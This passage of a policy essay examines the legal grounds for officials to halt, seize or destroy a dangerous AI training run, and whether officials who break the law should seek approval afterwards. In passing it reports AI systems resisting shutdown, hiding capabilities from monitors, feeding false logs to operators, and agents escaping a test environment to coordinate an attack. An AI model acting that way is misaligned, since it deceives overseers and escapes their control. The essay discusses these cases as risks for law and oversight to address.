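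The Defense Production Act also covers energy, so the order is still arguable. But its legal basis is weaker than that of an order to pause. Congress has passed a more specific statute on electricity emergencies, and that statute gives the government no authority to issue the order. The order might also fail in practice, since data centres have backup generators.

### Seizing the weights

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills hours before a strike. He reported this to Congress the next morning. Twelve days later he wrote again to say that it could reject the seizure. Congress took no action. On 2 June the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was unlawful because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

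Truman did much of what Lucius Wilmerding asked of an official who goes beyond the law, though he claimed the Constitution gave him the power to act. Locke might have taken Congress's silence as consent, but that silence did not help Truman in court.

A seizure of weights would face the same obstacle. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition certain property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Federal agents could lawfully seize the weights with a warrant, which a judge can grant by telephone. They would need evidence of a crime, such as evidence that an earlier version of the model had broken into somebody's computers. Training a dangerous model is not in itself a federal crime. Even with a warrant, taking a copy of the weights would not stop the training run.

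California's governor has a better claim than the president to take private property in an AI emergency. After proclaiming a state of emergency over extreme peril to people and property, the governor may commandeer private property for the response, and the state must pay its reasonable value. The law's drafters did not have model weights in mind, but its wording is broad. The governor could not use it on a data centre in another state.

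Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. If courts decide they do, a seizure could violate the company's constitutional rights, and Congress could not cure the violation by ratifying the seizure.

### Destroying the weights

No federal statute lets officials destroy the weights, but the common law offers a defence close to Locke's example of the burning house. In December 1849 San Francisco's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a man's house blown up to stop a fire that was spreading through the city. The owner sued, saying he could have saved more of his belongings. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853) the California Supreme Court ruled for Geary because the destruction had been necessary. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), when it refused compensation for oil depots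 the army had destroyed in Manila as Japanese troops approached.

These cases protect a person who destroys property, but they do not oblige the company to obey an order to destroy its own. The necessity must also be real. Everyone in San Francisco could see the fire, whereas the officials have a forecast that the company's engineers dispute. Even if the forecast is right, stopping the machines would normally remove the immediate danger and give the officials time to go to court. Destruction would therefore be unlawful unless nothing less would work, perhaps because the system was already copying itself elsewhere. An officer who only switched off the machines by hand would have a much stronger claim to the defence, and Chief Justice Taney's exception for immediate danger supports the same conclusion.

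| Order | Best legal basis | Main difficulty | Under current US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | Defense Production Act, or an injunction under *In re Debs* | Congress and the courts had other emergencies in mind | Arguable |
| Cut the power | Defense Production Act | The Federal Power Act provides for supplying electricity | Arguable, but weak |
| Seize the weights | A warrant, or a state governor's emergency power | *Youngstown*, if federal officials act without a warrant | Unlawful for federal officials without a warrant |
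| Destroy the weights | Necessity, under *Surocco v. Geary* | A pause would usually be enough | Unlawful, except as a last resort |

### The same run in Europe or Britain

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

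These powers suit a model already on sale. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the company would argue that the Commission had no authority over an unfinished training run. The Commission could answer that some duties begin earlier, because a company must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, and the company may learn this before training ends. But the duty to notify does not let the Commission stop the run, and a fine would come far too late. For an order that took effect within hours, officials would have to rely on the emergency law of the country where the data centre was located.

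British ministers have by far the widest emergency powers, although Britain has no dedicated AI act. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make regulations when an emergency is happening or about to happen, the need is urgent and existing law may not be enough. An emergency includes any event, whatever its cause, that threatens serious damage to human welfare through loss of life or disruption of energy or communications. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating or destroying property "with or without compensation". The monarch normally makes them, but a senior minister can do so alone if there is no time for that.

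If the data centre were in Britain, all four orders could therefore be lawful, provided that each was proportionate and compatible with human rights law. The minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. A refusal would not make earlier acts under the regulations illegal. Parliament would still judge the minister within days, but she would be risking only her career, since she would have had legal authority for what she did.

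### Proposals for new powers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a power "to block or deter deployment" of dangerous models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published shortly before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. By November, Amodei (2026) was proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government also be able to block risky training, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. This proposal fits the scenario best, and the evaluators could also give officials better evidence than a forecast from outside.

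The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict AI models, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Like an indemnity bill, the override would let Congress vote on a particular act soon after it happened, but officials would already have had legal authority when they acted.

A bill before Congress comes closer to an emergency power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the bill as letting the homeland security secretary order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is narrower and allows an order only after the secretary determines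 that a "covered incident has occurred". Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its capabilities from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, in each case outside structured testing.

In the scenario, officials expect to lose control of the system but have not lost it yet, so the bill would give them no power unless the half-trained model had already done one of these things. The bill also covers only companies that offer their models to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year, so it would not cover a secretive company with no customers, whatever that company trained. An order under the bill would require the company to preserve the weights, which rules out destroying them.

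Congress could close the main gap by letting the secretary act when an incident is imminent. Officials would then be acting on predictions, and would sometimes be wrong. The bill already lets a company challenge a mistaken order by asking the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and by going to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, so the company would have to stop while the secretary reviews the request.

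## Should officials who break the law to avert an AI catastrophe seek approval afterwards?

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, so an official who feared the training run in California might still have to choose between waiting and breaking the law. Suppose that, on the homeland security secretary's orders, federal agents enter the data centre at night without a warrant, switch off the machines and take the only copies of the weights. The company says that its model was harmless and that she has wasted a year of work.

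An official who breaks the law by taking an AI model's weights to avert a catastrophe should go to Congress within days, admit that she had no legal power to take them, and ask it to judge her. Congress should be ready to refuse, and it should not rely on approval afterwards as its plan for the next AI emergency.

Hardly anyone has written about this question. Most work on AI emergencies concerns who should be able to stop a dangerous system, and how. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions what a suitable emergency plan for the US government would be. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) write that legal obstacles "might be quickly disregarded" in a civilizational emergency, but then turn to a milder case. The arguments and proposed terms below are therefore inferences from embargoes, bank panics and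 riots, except those attributed to a named writer on AI.

### Why she should ask

According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the Commerce Department neither admitted a breach nor disclosed a specific national-security finding when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. A secretary who asks for approval afterwards has to say which law she broke, what she knew and who told her. Other companies may be training similar models with the same fault, and they would learn about it from her account.

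Her admission would also keep the legal limit in place, as the 1766 preamble did after the grain embargo. A later secretary could not then cite the seizure as a precedent for acting against a company that had merely displeased the president.

If the secretary seizes an AI system wrongly, someone also has to compensate the company. The House text of the AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, which gives some idea of the possible loss. The company would have little chance of recovering that much from the secretary, but Congress could provide the money in the same statute that decides whether to approve her actions.

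After an official stops a training run, somebody must still decide whether to destroy the weights, let the company resume under supervision, or halt similar runs elsewhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that after an emergency, governments will need to change how they govern advanced AI, and warns against "shallow, local patches". Elected legislators should make these decisions, and a request for approval puts the matter before them.

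An American secretary has little reason to ask Congress for approval afterwards, since she is well protected from damages and the president can pardon her federal crimes. She may prefer to call the seizure lawful and wait for public interest to fade. Congress would therefore have to make something she wants, such as keeping the weights, depend on her asking.

Another objection is that a full account of what the model could do might help somebody else build one. That risk justifies showing the technical details only to a few cleared experts, but not hiding the seizure or the law she broke.

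### Rewarding false alarms

Everybody in 1766 knew that food was expensive, and even Chatham's critics mostly thought his embargo was sensible. Experts disagree much more about AI. The secretary has a forecast, but the people who know the model best dispute it, and they work for the company. If Congress forgives her because she was sincerely afraid, the next official may act on an even weaker forecast.

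An example with made-up numbers shows how hard it is to fairly judge an official who acts on a warning. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 large training runs would produce a system nobody could control. Warning signs appear in 18 of those 20 runs and in 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Officials who acted on every warning would stop 116 runs, about five in six of them harmless.

Officials who stopped AI models that turned out to be harmless could still have been right to stop them. A two-week pause costs a company money, and a one-in-six chance of catastrophe is ample reason to impose one. But the same odds do not justify destroying all 116 models when a pause would give investigators time to look for the 18 dangerous ones. Congress should judge officials by the warning they had, the checks they made and the milder steps open to them, because judging by results would punish sensible officials five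 times in six.

Officials who prevent a disaster may find it difficult to show afterwards that the danger was real. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, within days of its second crash, the crashes had already shown that there was a problem. A prevented AI disaster leaves no such evidence. Perez met a similar difficulty when he studied 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Nothing had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them, but he cautions that cases in which a stop averts the harm are less likely to reach the database.

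After officials stop a training run, investigators can look for evidence of the danger by putting the model's saved weights on isolated machines and testing what it does. No comparable test could show whether the rebellion in Jamaica in October 1865 would have spread without the floggings. But a half-trained model may be harmless even if the finished one would not have been, and finishing it would recreate the danger. A capable system might also hide its abilities. Anthropic's safety policy, which Perez quotes, warns that future systems may be good at "deception, manipulation and obfuscation of evidence."

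Destroying the weights would rule out even this imperfect test, so Congress might never learn whether the secretary had prevented a catastrophe or wrecked a harmless product. An official who had made a mistake would therefore have a motive to destroy the weights. Unlike a pause, destruction would also be irreversible for the company.

### Evidence in other people's hands

The company would own much of the remaining evidence and could withhold test results as trade secrets. Perez points out that the developer usually knows the most about a model's capabilities and also has the most to lose if somebody stops it. The secretary might rely on an informer she could not name, as British ministers did in 1818. A rival company or a foreign government could plant a false warning to get a competitor's run stopped.

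The AI system itself may mislead honest people. Colgan and colleagues imagine an AI agent that breaks into hundreds of organizations over several weeks while feeding false logs to the firm that runs it. The firm's engineers could then swear truthfully that their monitoring had shown nothing wrong.

The first account of an AI emergency may be badly wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People at first thought a single system had strayed while pursuing its goal. Five weeks later, OpenAI's technical report and an independent investigation by researchers at METR and Redwood Research gave a different account. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up, and 700 had joined the attack. A legislature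 that voted on the incident in the first week would have relied on a mistaken account of what happened.

Secret or disputed evidence is a reason to delay judging officials and to seek outside help, but not to give up on judging them, because the secretary or the company would then decide the matter alone.

### When an official no longer needs consent

Lincoln needed Congress to legalize his new regiments, and Henry Paulson needed it to provide money. An official who needs nothing more from the legislature has much less reason to respect its decision.

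Seizing the weights of a very capable system could put the executive in that position. A government might use the system to watch opponents, write propaganda, attack computer networks, or do work that reluctant civil servants would otherwise refuse. The government would still need data centres, electricity and skilled staff, so it is hard to say how independent it could become. But if the secretary argues that the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, she cannot easily claim that it would be of no use to her. A stronger case for stopping the run therefore also gives Congress more reason to worry about who holds the weights.

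Approval after the fact could make a seizure of power look legitimate. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, says a security crisis can create a "mirage of consensus", in which critics fear looking disloyal and judges and leading legislators tend to defer to the executive. Jamaica's Assembly indemnified Governor Eyre under similar pressure and soon afterwards voted to abolish itself.

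Defenders of approval can reply that a duty to seek it sets a deadline everybody knows. If the secretary has not appeared before Congress by then, the public knows that something is wrong. The warning would help only while somebody can still act on it. If she already has enough power to ignore Congress, no condition attached to an indemnity will restrain her.

The protection therefore has to come earlier, when the official chooses how to act. She should choose the act that stops the danger while leaving her with the least power. If switching off the machines would be enough, she should do that rather than take the AI model's weights, which she could use afterwards. If she must take the weights, she should hand them at once to somebody who cannot run them, such as a court that stores an encrypted copy while a separate body keeps the key.

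### Excusing the legislature from legislating

Parliament put the power into law 81 years after ministers first promised the Bank of England an indemnity. Congress could be as slow with AI. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, late September 2026) judged that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November elections, and that the only measure it could plausibly pass concerned electricity costs. Legislators can avoid a difficult vote if they expect an official to break the law in an emergency and expect to forgive her afterwards.

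The Bank's history gives little reason to expect that an illegal act and a public request for approval would force Congress to face the problem, although *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that governments may need an emergency before they worry enough to consider halting dangerous work. If Congress approves a seizure, it should decide in the same session whether the next secretary will have a legal power to act.

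### Three arrangements

A legislature could give officials standing powers with strict limits, commit to voting within days of any emergency order, or leave officials to break the law and ask for approval afterwards.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, is a good example of a standing power. It would close the gap in the Kill Switch Act by allowing action before an incident occurs. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, explains that the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, from one incident. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90, and the secretary would have to make a new finding to renew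 an order. The company would get a quick hearing, where the government would have to prove its case.

Under this bill, an official could have paused the run lawfully, even if the company had no revenue. She might still have lacked the evidence to do so, because only the outside auditors of about five very large companies would have to refer dangers to the secretary, and the bill includes no power to demand documents.

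Other proposals are less complete. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", with the bill's text to follow. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that nobody has specified what evidence would meet that standard. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to let the federal government block unsafe models, in a bill that would also override state AI laws.

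Standing emergency powers have a poor record when their limits are loose. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) notes that an American president has broad discretion to declare a national emergency, which gives access to powers in 137 provisions of federal law. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2021) argues that President Trump used this discretion to declare a border emergency on a pretext, and that neither Congress nor the courts could do much about it.

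A broad power can also provoke people into removing it altogether. In 2020, Michigan's governor issued nearly 200 pandemic orders before the state's supreme court ruled that she needed the legislature's approval to continue. The Mackinac Center, whose lawyers supported the case against her, recounts this in *Trump, Whitmer and the Problem of Emergency Powers*. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab (2026) thinks many state legislatures then overcorrected by stripping governors of powers they will need again. Strict limits on an emergency power over AI might make people less likely to remove it after its first use.

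As Perez proposes, each emergency order should state its reasons, expire soon unless officials show a continuing need, and specify what the company must do before it can resume. The Clean Air Act provides a precedent by letting the environmental regulator issue its own emergency order for up to sixty days when it has no time to sue.

The second arrangement adds an early vote. Weiss (2021), in *Binding The Bound State*, proposes a fast-track procedure for legislatures to approve governors' pandemic measures. Congress could not vote before the secretary acted, because she had only hours, but it could let her impose a pause that ended after a week unless both Houses extended it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly recommends that an AI laboratory let any technician halt a run immediately but allow only senior people to prolong the halt.

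A quick vote stops an official from keeping control merely because nobody objects, but it also means that frightened legislators must decide on evidence they have barely seen. Jamaica's Assembly indemnified everyone in only three days, while the Commons spent a week on the Irish deportations in 1923 and settled on much better terms.

Congress can avoid most of this trouble by voting separately on whether to continue the pause and whether to forgive the secretary. It has to vote quickly on the pause, since the company is losing money and the danger may be real. The vote on forgiveness can wait several months for an inquiry, while the secretary remains exposed to whatever liability the law still imposes.

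Acting illegally and then seeking approval is the only one of these arrangements that can deal with a danger that the law's drafters did not foresee. Even the FRONTIER Act would let an official only suspend a training run, not seize the model's weights. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the act would be the only legal way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk. Seizing the weights would therefore be plainly illegal, and the secretary would have to admit this or invent an excuse.

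| Arrangement | What the secretary does that night | Failures it guards against | Failures it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing power with strict limits | Makes a written finding and pauses the run lawfully | No legal way to act; control without an end date; no early hearing | Dangers the drafters missed; invented emergencies, if judges defer |
| Legislative vote within days | Imposes a short pause that lapses unless Congress extends it | Silence counting as consent; one official keeping control | Panic, party loyalty and poor information |
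| Illegal action and a request | Acts without power and asks Congress to judge her | A danger no statute covers; strained readings of old laws becoming precedents | Concealment; routine forgiveness; an official who no longer needs consent |

The best plan combines a standing power to act with approval afterwards. Congress should let officials pause a run for a few days and should vote quickly on any extension. Officials would then need to break the law only when a pause could not stop the danger, and requests for approval would be rare enough for Congress to examine each one properly.

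### Terms that could discipline a request

Congress should publish its terms for approval before any emergency, so that officials know what it will refuse. Meeting the terms would allow the secretary to make her case, but Congress could still reject it.

The official should report the act within 72 hours and acknowledge that it was illegal. The FRONTIER Act would give companies that long to report a serious incident, and an official who has broken the law should get no longer. Truman reported his seizure of the steel mills the next morning. Lincoln did not disclose the $2 million until the following year, when members of Congress could no longer influence how his agents spent it. Congress should refuse approval to anyone who deliberately hides the act.

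The official's agents should preserve the evidence. In 1801 Parliament indemnified officials for eight years of arrests without making them explain any of them. Perez warns that cutting power to a data centre may corrupt the logs that investigators need, so agents should copy the logs first if they can do so safely. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to keep its weights and operating data after an order. Officials should have the same duty, and if they destroy the weights without a compelling reason, Congress should assume that the weights would have been evidence against them.

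Independent specialists should examine the evidence before Congress votes on the secretary's liability. In 1818, secret committees relied on the government's own papers, and the Jamaican act let Eyre certify his subordinates' good faith. The reviewers should not work for the government, the company or its competitors. They should test the model's weights, question the engineers and report separately on what the secretary knew and what turned out to be true. If the technical evidence has to stay secret, they can still publish their conclusions.

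Congress should then vote on each act separately, which the senators of 1861 had no chance to do. The secretary may have been right to switch off the machines but wrong to take the weights. In a single vote on "the emergency response", members who wanted to approve the shutdown would also have to excuse the seizure of the weights.

Compensation should come from the Treasury. Alexander Phillips received no compensation for being flogged, and the people of the Punjab paid through fines and taxes for what officials had done to them. An AI company is a less sympathetic victim, and paying the full value of a model that really was about to cause a catastrophe would reward recklessness. Courts have refused compensation to owners whose property officials destroyed out of real necessity. Under a fair rule, the government would pay the company in full if the reviewers found the model harmless, and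 less or nothing if it was dangerous or the company had concealed warning signs. This would give the government a financial motive to exaggerate the danger, which is another reason for the reviewers to be independent.

The secretary's custody of the model's weights should end after thirty days unless Congress extends it. A fixed limit matters because Natal's government kept martial law in force until its indemnity was secure, so the officials who wanted forgiveness also decided how long their power would last. If Congress does not extend custody, the weights should go to a court rather than straight back to the company, so that a deadlock in Congress does not accidentally allow a dangerous run to restart. The company could then ask the court to return them.

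Congress should rule out approval for some acts. Eyre's indemnity covered men who had flogged and hanged prisoners, and the Indian act of 1919 extended to the shooting at Amritsar. No AI emergency could justify torturing an engineer, killing people who posed no threat or locking up critics. A framework for emergency powers published by Lawfare accepts some lasting changes but excludes any that abolish free and fair elections. Congress should also refuse to approve any use of the seized model except testing and containment, because putting it to work for the government goes beyond what the emergency required.

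Nobody should promise approval in advance, because a promise would make it as awkward for Congress to refuse as it was for Parliament in 1857. A president can still promise a pardon, and Congress cannot forbid that, but Congress can refuse to approve any act that followed such a promise.

Some officials would say they dare not act without a promise of immunity, but fear of the law is not the only thing that stops people. Perez describes how, for more than twenty minutes in February 2026, riders at a Massachusetts station passed a man caught in an escalator. Nobody pressed the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to. Clear instructions and practice might do more than such a promise to make an official act in time.

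A later Congress could waive any of these terms for a popular secretary. The most reliable terms would therefore be those that Congress enacts now and that take effect without another vote. If Congress could not agree on anything after the seizure, the secretary would still lose the weights on the thirtieth day, and the company could ask a court to give them back.
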